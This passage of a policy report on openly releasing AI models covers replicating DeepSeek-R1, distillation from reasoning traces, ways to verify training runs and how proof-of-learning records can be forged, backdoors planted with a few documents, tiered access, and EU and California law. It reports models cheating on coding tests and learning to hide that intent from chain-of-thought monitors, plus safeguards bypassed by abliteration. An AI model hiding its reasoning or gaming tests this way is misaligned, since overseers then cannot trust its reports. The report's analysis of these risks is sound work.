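If the cost of the larger Apertus also fell by 2.5 times a year, its $16 million would shrink to about $1 million in three years. Large models may not follow that trend, because enthusiasts have put unusual effort into GPT-2 and can test a new idea on it in an afternoon. Hardware prices may not fall either. Epoch AI took $2 an hour as typical for an H100 in its 2024 estimates, well below the recent $2.74. Still, a developer that withholds its pipeline should expect only a delay and plan how to use it.

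### DeepSeek-R1, a method without its code or data

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It published the weights, a paper and six smaller models it had trained on R1's answers. The licence explicitly allowed distillation. DeepSeek did not publish the training data or training code.

The paper describes the method in outline. DeepSeek started from its own base model, V3, and used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. R1-Zero, which had no other post-training, learned to write long chains of reasoning, but its output was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand worked examples before the reinforcement learning. It later fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then ran more reinforcement learning.

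DeepSeek later put the cost of these stages at $294,000. The final run for V3 had cost about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. A team that wanted to repeat R1 could avoid the larger expense by downloading V3 or another open base model.

Outsiders began at once, and different groups rebuilt different parts:

| Project | What it rebuilt | Time after R1 | Result |
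|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero, from a Berkeley group | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, with small models | 4 days | Models learned to check and revise their answers, for under $30 |
| DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University | Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | About 8 weeks | 50% on a competition mathematics test, against DeepSeek's 47% |
| Open-R1, from Hugging Face | The reasoning examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them | About 4 months | 52.7% on the same test, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent |

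DAPO gives some idea of what DeepSeek's paper left out. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first applied DeepSeek's published method, their model scored only 30%. Although they were well equipped, the missing details meant they needed weeks of work and several changes to the training to pass DeepSeek's 47%. They then published their own code and data so that others could build on them.

Open-R1 got close to its target, though not on every test. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its model scored 89.0%, against 93.5% for DeepSeek's. Hugging Face finished the first step, distillation, in May 2025, but it had also planned to rebuild the reinforcement learning and then the whole sequence of stages. Distillation didn't require knowing how DeepSeek had made R1, because Hugging Face could run R1 and collect its answers. None of the three projects rebuilt R1 at full size.

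DeepSeek's own comparison shows that, for training a good small reasoning model, those answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. A 32-billion-parameter base model scored 47% on the competition test after direct reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers.

### Reasoning traces help auditors and imitators

Deciding whether to release reasoning traces is hard because they help outsiders monitor a model but are also excellent material for training another one. A developer can't easily separate the two uses, since both depend on seeing the steps in full.

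Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps another model catch it cheating on programming tasks, such as by making a test pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. But a reasoning trace can omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave models hints that affected their answers, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Auditors can therefore use traces to find behaviour worth investigating, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

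Even very few traces can greatly help others imitate a model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $19 at October's price, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The base model must already have had most of the necessary ability, so 1,000 traces probably would not turn a weak model into a strong one.

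When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and safety. On safety, it argued that reasoning traces are useful for monitoring only if the developer doesn't train the model to make them presentable, and it didn't want to show users unfiltered reasoning. Baker and colleagues later supported part of this argument. When they penalised a model for revealing an intention to cheat, it sometimes learned to cheat without revealing the intention.

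Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible in February 2025 and warned that attackers might use the reasoning to plan better jailbreaks. It began summarising long reasoning traces three months later, with Claude 4.

In February 2026 three companies complained publicly about distillation. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using less visible methods than before. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone, according to Denain and Wu. That is about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models.

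These figures come from the companies' own logs, and all three companies have a commercial interest in restricting competitors. There is little independent evidence. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence because the model could have learned the name from web pages.

Hiding reasoning traces makes distillation less efficient but doesn't stop it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces a usable substitute for the hidden traces. Ordinary answers are also good training material. But hiding traces takes away one of the few ways for outsiders to see what a hosted model is doing.

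The safety argument is stronger for withholding raw traces from ordinary users than from auditors. An auditor may need a few thousand traces, chosen at random or from worrying cases, and the developer can forbid training on them. *s1* demonstrates that even a small set can help an imitator, so the auditor has to keep the traces secure. A developer that shows only summaries should report how often they omit something an auditor would want to know. Developers of open-weight models can't hide output traces, since anyone who runs the model can read them.

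### Evo 2 and the limits of leaving something out

Some developers try to publish everything and still prevent one kind of misuse by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 is trained on DNA, and biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. The institute and its partners released the weights, training code and data.

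Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained their model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. They reported that it performed poorly on these viruses, as they had intended.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the safeguard would last. They fine-tuned the open model on the kind of material that had been excluded, and it regained some of the missing ability. Predicting something about a virus does not amount to being able to make one, but this partial recovery took an outside group less than a year and far less computing than training Evo 2 had.

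The text filtering in *Deep Ignorance* held up much better under fine-tuning than safeguards added after training. Whether an omission protects anyone depends on how easily other people can get the missing material and how much of it the model needs. Withholding Evo 2's training code would have made little difference to Black and colleagues, who started from the weights. A developer that relies on an omission should try to reverse it before release and compare the result with what people can already do using other tools. It can publish how much ability the model regained without publishing the material or settings used.

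## Check that the published parts belong to the published model

People who download a fully open model usually assume that the developer produced the weights by running the published code on the published data. If the developer used different code or data, an audit of the published data may reveal little about the model. For example, an auditor may find no medical records because the developer removed them from the dataset after training. Zingg and colleagues argue that users of large models have no practical way to rule this out, so they still have to trust the developer.

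### Why the comparison with open-source software fails

Zingg and colleagues describe four ways open models differ from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and enough readers should eventually find the bugs. These differences weaken the comparison that advocates of open models often make between the two.

Limited reproducibility matters most here. If programmers have set up what they call a reproducible build, anyone can compile the program's published source code and check whether the result matches the version people download, bit for bit. The equivalent check for a model is to train it again, which can cost millions of dollars. The new weights will almost certainly differ even if the developer was honest, so a mismatch doesn't show that anything is wrong.

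Models are also hard to patch. Most software security fixes change a few lines and reach users through app stores or automatic updates. Fine-tuning a model to remove a flaw, by contrast, is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to detect. The dependable fix is to retrain from scratch, but existing copies may never be updated.

A flaw in a model can also harm people who have never used the model. A flaw in a program mostly harms whoever runs it, so they have a reason to install the fix. But someone who uses a jailbroken model to attack others will keep the old version.

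The last difference is that models are hard to interpret. Programmers write code for other people to read, but nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. The training data is readable but far too large to inspect closely enough to find a deliberate weakness.

The problems with patching and with harm to outsiders affect every open-weight model, whatever else the developer publishes. Reproducibility and interpretability determine whether publishing the data and code gives users more reason to trust the weights.

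### Why training twice gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time, so even runs with the same seed can gradually diverge.

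*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes that appear when the hardware changes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different makes of chip, and many data loaders reorder the text when the number of GPUs changes.

Developers can prevent much of this on their own machines. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, although *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch, a widely used library, guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. DeepSeek wrote its own deterministic code for training and running its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this added minimal overhead and helped engineers trace faults such as sudden rises in the loss.

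Zingg and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they describe current frontier training as non-deterministic. But DeepSeek's work doesn't help outsiders check V4, because the company published the weights without the data or the pipeline. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) wants exact rebuilding to become the standard for open AI, and points out that even the highest class of the Model Openness Framework doesn't guarantee it.

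### What a user can check today

The table lists the available checks from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it proves | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes | The download is the file that the developer published | How the developer made it |
| Read the code | The published program does what the documentation claims | That the developer ran a different program |
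| Scan the data | The published data contains certain material, or probably doesn't | Data missing from the release, or planted text that looks ordinary |
| Rerun the benchmarks | The model has the claimed abilities | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| Retrain one segment | The data and code lead from one checkpoint to roughly the next | False segments that nobody reruns, or a few extra documents |

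Even the checks that take little effort can catch some real attacks. Comparing hashes protects users from someone who alters a popular model and uploads it elsewhere under the same name. Reading the code can reveal malicious loading scripts, which researchers have found in some models on Hugging Face, or a program that feeds the model data in a manipulative order. Benchmarks are more informative for downloaded models than for hosted ones, because users know they will run the same copy they tested.

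None of the first four checks connects the weights to the data. Retraining a segment does, and it works like this:

1. The auditor loads a published checkpoint, *W*₁, along with its optimizer state.
2. The auditor trains it on the data that the developer says came next, in the same order and with the same settings, to get new weights, *V*.
3. The auditor measures how far *V* is from the next published checkpoint, *W*₂, and divides this by the average distance that the two runs moved:

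error = ‖*V* − *W*₂‖ / ½(‖*V* − *W*₁‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold. A strict threshold will reject some honest developers because of rounding differences, and a loose one will accept some forgeries.

### Proof-of-learning and how to forge it

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends this check to a whole training run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the proof as a series of checkpoints, each with a record of the data that produced it and other information such as the optimizer state. Rerunning every segment between checkpoints would repeat the whole run, so the auditor reruns only some.

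Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 10. An auditor who reruns 20 at random has about an 18% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to rerun about a fifth of the segments.

A more serious problem is that a developer can forge a record in which every segment looks right. It could pass off starting weights that are already close to the finished model as random, or invent data that pushes the weights towards that model. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) lists four kinds of forgery that Jia's team considered, including an invalid record that still passes the check. Later researchers broke the original scheme, and Zingg and colleagues consider it too fragile to rely on.

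*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two defences. The developer commits to a random seed before training, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose convenient ones afterwards. The auditor also tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just been trained on the data the developer claims was used.

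This second defence works because a model briefly memorises the text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measured memorisation as the model's average loss on unseen text minus its loss on the text in question. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, memorisation was typically highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a text.

Suppose the auditor sets a threshold for the increase in memorisation so that 10% of unseen texts fall below it. If only 1% of the claimed training texts fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 10% of the claimed texts. This test needs no retraining, so an auditor can apply it to every segment. It could also catch honest mistakes, such as when the first Apertus pretraining run silently left out the mathematics and the code.

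Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught all the attacks published by then and can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for the original training run. They don't claim the methods would withstand new attacks, and they concede that any check using much less computing than the original training will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few documents in the dataset.

### Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for whole training runs

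A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. A developer could in principle use such proofs to verify every training step while keeping the data and weights secret, but they would have to cover all the arithmetic in each step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 80,000 steps would take more than two years, and a frontier language model needs far more arithmetic per step.

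Liang and colleagues instead let a developer prove a finished model's test score. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the texts. For the operations the team measured, creating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion.

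Such a proof shows how a model performs but not what the developer trained it on. It would be most useful for closed models, since anyone who has the weights can run the test themselves.

### Verifiable training and the OPEN-1B run

Verifiable training lets an auditor repeat a run and get exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by having the developer record some of its rounding decisions. When a number falls so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the auditor rounds it the way the developer recorded.

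The developer also hashes its results during training and combines the hashes into one. The auditor does the same and compares the final hashes. If they differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs diverged, so a judge can determine which side is wrong without repeating the whole run. For a run of 80,000 steps, the search needs about 17 comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated the method on models with 23 million and 117 million parameters.

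In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 400 billion tokens with a related method. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that performs every operation in a fixed order and gives identical results on several makes of chip. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can replay one step on one computer, which does the work of all 48 original GPUs in turn. If the developer had secretly added even one document to that step, the replayed step's hash shouldn't match the published one.

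Auditors can divide the 80,957 steps among themselves, but replaying all of them would take roughly as much computing as the original run. A typical step kept 48 H100s busy for 28 seconds, so replaying it would take one H100 about 22 minutes and a laptop much longer.

Donaghy and colleagues report that exact repetition also made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. That figure leaves out the time spent hashing each step, and with hashing included, their measured speeds imply a slowdown of nearly seven times. Partly because of this slowdown, they trained on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, and their model averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, against 61.5 for Ai2's. If the larger Apertus 1.0 model had been five times as expensive to train, its final run would have cost about $80 million instead of $16 million.

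OPEN-1B is the strongest evidence so far that outsiders could check a whole pretraining run, but the report comes from the company that trained the model and includes no results from outside auditors. The software that makes exact replay possible is also proprietary. The audit covers only pretraining, so the method is untested on reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data.

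### Attested training moves the trust to the chip maker

In attested training, the developer runs its training code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then adds hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. A user can check the published files against this signed report without retraining the model.

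The user now has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips instead of the developer's account of the training. Researchers have broken into such environments. Zingg and colleagues say attested training has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. NVIDIA has extended the protection to some of its GPUs, so those limits may not last.

Zingg and colleagues note that the public gets the full benefit only from open models, since users need the published files to compare with the report. For closed models, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests using a sealed computing cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster would run the auditor's checks on the developer's private records and report only the result.

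### A few planted documents can be enough

A perfect match between weights and data does not show that the data is safe. Someone can plant documents in a training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that this can take only a few documents, and that the number needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Planted documents are therefore rarer and harder to find in larger datasets.

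OPEN-1B's training data comes from a collection of about 332 million documents. If 100 of them were planted, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it. Automated scans can miss planted text that their designers didn't anticipate, and the text doesn't have to include examples of the behaviour it produces. Tools that examine the finished model catch some poisoning but often miss kinds that work without a trigger. Cryptographers have also shown that, in theory, some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with the weights.

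Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit can detect backdoors planted through undisclosed data. That is an advance, but a dishonest developer could publish the documents that plant a backdoor with the rest of its training data. If someone found them, the developer could say that a stranger had posted them on the web, and that would be hard to disprove.

Zingg and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's control over the sample. The developer would publish a hash of a large pool of documents, and random numbers from a public source would then determine which documents to use and in what order. A dishonest developer would have to plant more documents in the pool to be sure that enough of them ended up in the sample, and people might notice them there. Nobody has shown how well this works in practice, and users would still need a way to confirm that the developer trained on the chosen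 sample.

### Open models with closed parts

Many fully open models, including Nemotron, were trained partly on text generated by other language models. Even if the developer publishes all of that text, readers also need to know what shaped the model that generated it. Zingg and colleagues warn that the new model may inherit biases the developer doesn't know about, much as Apertus 1.5 may have picked up another model's identity from text that never mentions it.

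An exact replay or an attestation wouldn't catch this, because the developer really did train on that text. Licensing checks have a similar gap, since a developer that has checked its rights to every dataset it uses still can't check what a closed model was trained on. The developer should at least publish the name and version of each model that wrote or scored training examples, the prompts, and the share of the data involved. Auditors could then test the generating model for the same fault, if it is still available.

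### How much openness helps despite these gaps

Publishing data and code along with the weights makes it harder for a developer to deceive people, because any deception has to be consistent with files that outsiders can study for years. Zingg and colleagues accept this but warn that users may overestimate the protection. Their argument concerns deliberate deception, but honest mistakes are probably more common, and published data helps people find those even without proof of where the weights came from.

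Deterrence is a weaker argument. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness discourages cheating much when detection is unlikely. Whether it does depends on the size of the lie and who is telling it. An established company that secretly trained on a large set of pirated books would risk its reputation if auditors reran even a few segments, and an 18% chance of exposure might deter it. Someone who plants 100 documents faces a much smaller risk and has a ready excuse.

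The best argument for publishing the data and code now is that the tools will improve. Zingg and colleagues agree that better scanners or attested training at frontier scale would make open data much more valuable. Future scanners will work on today's releases, but a developer can't add an attestation or a fixed order of operations to a finished run. The developer has to commit to the seed and hash the data before training starts, then keep the data order and save the optimizer state for some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. These steps add little to the cost of a large run. After training, the developer can let an outside group choose which segments between those checkpoints to rerun and publish the errors it finds.

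## Set access, timing and licence for each part

A developer can set different terms for each component. It can let anyone download the training code, show confidential data only to approved researchers on its own servers, and withhold a list of weapons-related documents. It can also release the components at different times.

### What control each kind of access leaves

| Access | Control the developer keeps | Can the developer take it back? | Who is shut out |
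|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Only a legal claim against people who break the licence | No | People without the hardware or skill to use it |
| Gated download, open to anyone who accepts terms | A record of who agreed, and a way to contact them | Only for future downloads | People whose employer or government won't accept the terms |
| Download on request | The choice of recipients | Only by asking them to delete their copies | People the developer doesn't know or doesn't answer |
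| Vetted researchers, on the developer's servers | The choice of users, what they can run, and a log of their work | Yes, apart from what they have learned | People without a recognised institution or an approved project |
| Withheld | Full control, unless someone leaks the file | The developer can open it later | Everyone else |

People who accept terms before downloading a file can still pass it on. Solaiman considers gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share files and logins within their own circles, but she still regards the gate as a barrier. Access on the developer's servers is much easier to control, because the developer can close an account at any time.

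Vetting can also hinder research. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer who admits only experts in a few priority areas may miss contributions it didn't foresee. For sensitive data, they point to the Five Safes, a framework that statistics offices use to decide who may work with confidential records. It covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the results to be released.

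Staged release depends on keeping the unreleased parts secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer planning a staged release should therefore finish any urgent safety work before it sends a copy of the weights to the first outside partner.

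### A published component helps only people who can use it

Solaiman's 2023 categories describe what a developer makes available. In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues argued that access also depends on whether people can afford the component (resources), get it working (technical usability) and find it useful for their language or task (utility).

Their cost estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B show how much resources matter. The weights take up 810 gigabytes in their original 16-bit format, and an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 11. The longest prompts need another 123 gigabytes, which raises the number to 12. At the early 2025 price of about $25,000 each, the processors alone would cost about $300,000.

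Compression can lower this barrier considerably. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is even larger, at 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed, but *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists compressed versions from 217 gigabytes upwards. A 467-gigabyte version should just fit on a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. The smallest versions lose a lot of quality. People who can't buy the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company, so a model's size isn't a dependable safeguard.

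Large datasets have the same problem. Solaiman and colleagues give the size of the Pile, the text collection used for the Pythia models, as 1,346 gigabytes. With 334 billion tokens, that is about four bytes per token, so a 15-trillion-token dataset would need about 60 terabytes. Many university groups couldn't store or search it. Ai2's 150-billion-token sample for Olmo 3 would need only about 600 gigabytes at the same rate, so a sample or a search tool can give more people usable access than the full dataset does.

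If public code depends on a library that only the developer's staff can install, nobody else can run it. Good documentation and a simple interface make a release easier to use, but Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces also help malicious users who have little technical skill. A developer that publishes a one-click application with its weights should include those users in its risk analysis.

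### Apertus 1.5 uses a gate to keep in touch with users

The Apertus developers put the finished models behind a gated download on Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues say the gate is meant to record that the user accepted the acceptable-use policy and to let the developers send updates to people who deploy the models. The versions from each post-training stage have the same gate and Apache 2.0 licence. The code and datasets also have permissive licences.

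Applying the same gate to every version was sensible. If the developers had gated only the final model, anyone who disliked the terms could have taken the version from one stage earlier.

The contact list may be more valuable than the recorded consent. A developer of open weights can't force anyone to install a corrected version, but it can use the list to at least tell a hospital that one exists. The gate won't reach everyone, because Apache 2.0 lets people redistribute the model, and someone who gets it from another site may never see the policy. The gate also doesn't identify dangerous users, so if the risk analysis shows that users need vetting, the developer needs a stricter form of access.

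### GLM-5.3 and what a two-week delay can do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until 28 August. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would take two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

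Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, describe a strict order in which security partners get access first, wider access and an API follow, and the weights come last. But My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and API from launch. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* adds that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. These accounts could all be accurate if the public got a restricted version while partners tested the full one, but then partners had little or no head start on the restricted version.

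The delay could have helped in two ways. One was by improving the safeguards, but this probably achieved little once people could download the weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic bypassed the safeguards with relatively simple techniques. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals by abliteration while keeping most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI found much the same when it removed the refusals from gpt-oss. Z.ai itself acknowledged that it can't control how people modify the published model.

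The two-week delay could also have given defenders time to fix software. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge reports that only 53 of these findings were public at the time of the announcement, while Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. Two weeks is a short time for that many repairs, and Z.ai's release date didn't depend on how many were finished. A better plan would have made the release wait for a condition, such as fixes for most of the critical flaws, and set a latest date so that one slow project couldn't block it forever.

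As Cornelißen notes, outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved during the delay. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and published a report on what it had learned. A developer that delays for safety should likewise publish what its partners tested, what they found and what it changed as a result.

Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Developers often give smaller models looser terms. Solaiman and colleagues mention that Alibaba did so with its Qwen2 family. But size is only a rough guide to danger. In Anthropic's tests, Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. A developer should therefore test each model before deciding on its terms.

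### Publishing data with deliberate gaps

When NVIDIA announced its Nemotron 3 models in December 2025, it promised to publish all the training data it had the right to redistribute. This is a reasonable rule for a company that trains on licensed text, since Zingg and colleagues note that the owners of such text rarely allow it to be published.

Withheld data still limits what outsiders can conclude. If a developer withholds 2% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, the missing 200 billion tokens could include every well-known benchmark. An auditor who finds no test questions in the published 98% therefore can't say that the model never saw them. The developer can reduce this problem by listing each withheld dataset's name, version, size and purpose, and letting an auditor search the data on the developer's servers. It should also say which data it withholds because of other people's rights and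 which it withholds by choice, since a rights holder may later change its mind.

Biologists face a similar choice for safety reasons. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, a scheme modelled on laboratory safety levels. It would leave most biological data open and restrict a small amount that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved scientists could still work with the restricted data in secure computing environments.

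The main argument for this approach is that it places no burden on most researchers. It also restricts the data before anyone trains on it, which works better than trying to remove knowledge from finished weights. But someone has to decide which data are dangerous, and scientists outside rich institutions may find it hard to get approval. The scheme also can't do much about data that are already public, as outsiders showed when they restored part of what Evo 2's developers had left out. Restrictions should therefore work best for new, unpublished experimental results.

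A language-model developer can apply this idea to its own data by publishing the ordinary biology text, withholding the narrow part that its experts consider hazardous, and reporting how much it withheld and why.

### A separate licence for code, data and weights

| Component | What its licence can permit | What the licence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Running, changing and sharing the programs; Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents | The terms for data or weights that the code produces |
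| Data | Use of the developer's own selection, labels and annotations | The rights of people who wrote the text or whose details appear in it |
| Weights | Running, fine-tuning and sharing the model | Whether copyright protects weights at all, which courts have not settled |

The second row causes the most trouble because a developer can put a permissive licence on a collection of web pages but can't grant rights that belong to the pages' authors. A company that reuses the collection should check each source's licence, which it can do only if the developer lists the sources.

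Developers can use a custom licence to add conditions on the use of their weights. GLM-5.3's licence resembles the MIT licence except for one clause. According to Cornelißen, this clause requires a company that sells access to models and earns more than $10 billion in 12 consecutive months to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Few companies are that large, but the clause means that GLM-5.3 isn't open source in the usual sense.

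Solaiman and colleagues caution that custom licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and for developers to enforce. Tse and colleagues say that use restrictions also get lost as people modify and re-upload models. A restriction can deter a company with lawyers and a reputation, but not a criminal. A standard licence is better unless the developer needs a specific condition and is prepared to enforce it.

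### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Articles 53 and 54 lift some of these duties for open-source models:

| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source model without systemic risk? |
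|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. It doesn't have to publish any training data or code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. Two duties remain because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

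The Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret the licence condition strictly, ruling out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict use above a certain number of users. They allow proportionate safety restrictions and reasonable checks on who is downloading the model. Apertus 1.5 therefore probably qualifies despite its gate, depending on the exact terms of its use policy. GLM-5.3 is more doubtful. Z.ai could defend its review as a safety measure, but the licence requires it based on a company's revenue rather than on risk.

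Models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must test them (including by deliberately attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The exemption exists because open models are already transparent, but transparency doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous. According to the preamble, developers may also find it harder to comply after an open release because they no longer control the model.

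This affects timing because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can happen long before release. The larger Apertus model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations for version 1.0. Version 1.5 adds 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to about three-quarters of the threshold. Another round of training on 2.55 trillion tokens, 17 times the size of Ai2's 150-billion-token sample, would keep the model below the threshold, but a much larger round would take it over.

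Companies that modify an open model can take on duties of their own. The guidelines treat a company as the developer of a new model if its modifications use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

### Whether the exemption weakens scrutiny

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) surveyed more than 45 generative systems and found that many developers advertised their models as open source but published only the weights and withheld information about training data. It warned regulators against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. The AI Act's exemption is vulnerable to this criticism because it doesn't require developers to release data or training code. A developer that publishes its weights with a short description doesn't have to prepare the fuller documentation that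 regulators could request from a closed competitor.

Defenders of the exemption reply that outsiders can test an open model directly, and that paperwork burdens universities and small companies most. The duties on copyright and training content, which testing the weights can't replace, still apply. The documentation that the Act no longer requires was meant for regulators and companies that build on the model, not for the public.

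The reply is convincing for questions about a model's behaviour but weaker for questions about how the developer made it. Tests of the weights can't answer those questions, and a summary covers them only in outline. A regulator investigating a fault in a weights-only model may therefore have less information than it would for a closed one. A developer that wants to use the exemption in good faith should prepare the technical documentation anyway and publish most of it, which takes little extra work if it kept good records during training.

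### California asks about training data whether or not the model is open

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe the data used to train generative AI that they offer to Californians. It covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022, including open-source ones. A company that substantially modifies a model, including by fine-tuning, must also describe its data.

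The developer must publish a high-level description of its datasets on its website. The description must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed any. It must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that complying would reveal trade secrets, so developers should check the law's current status before relying on this outline.

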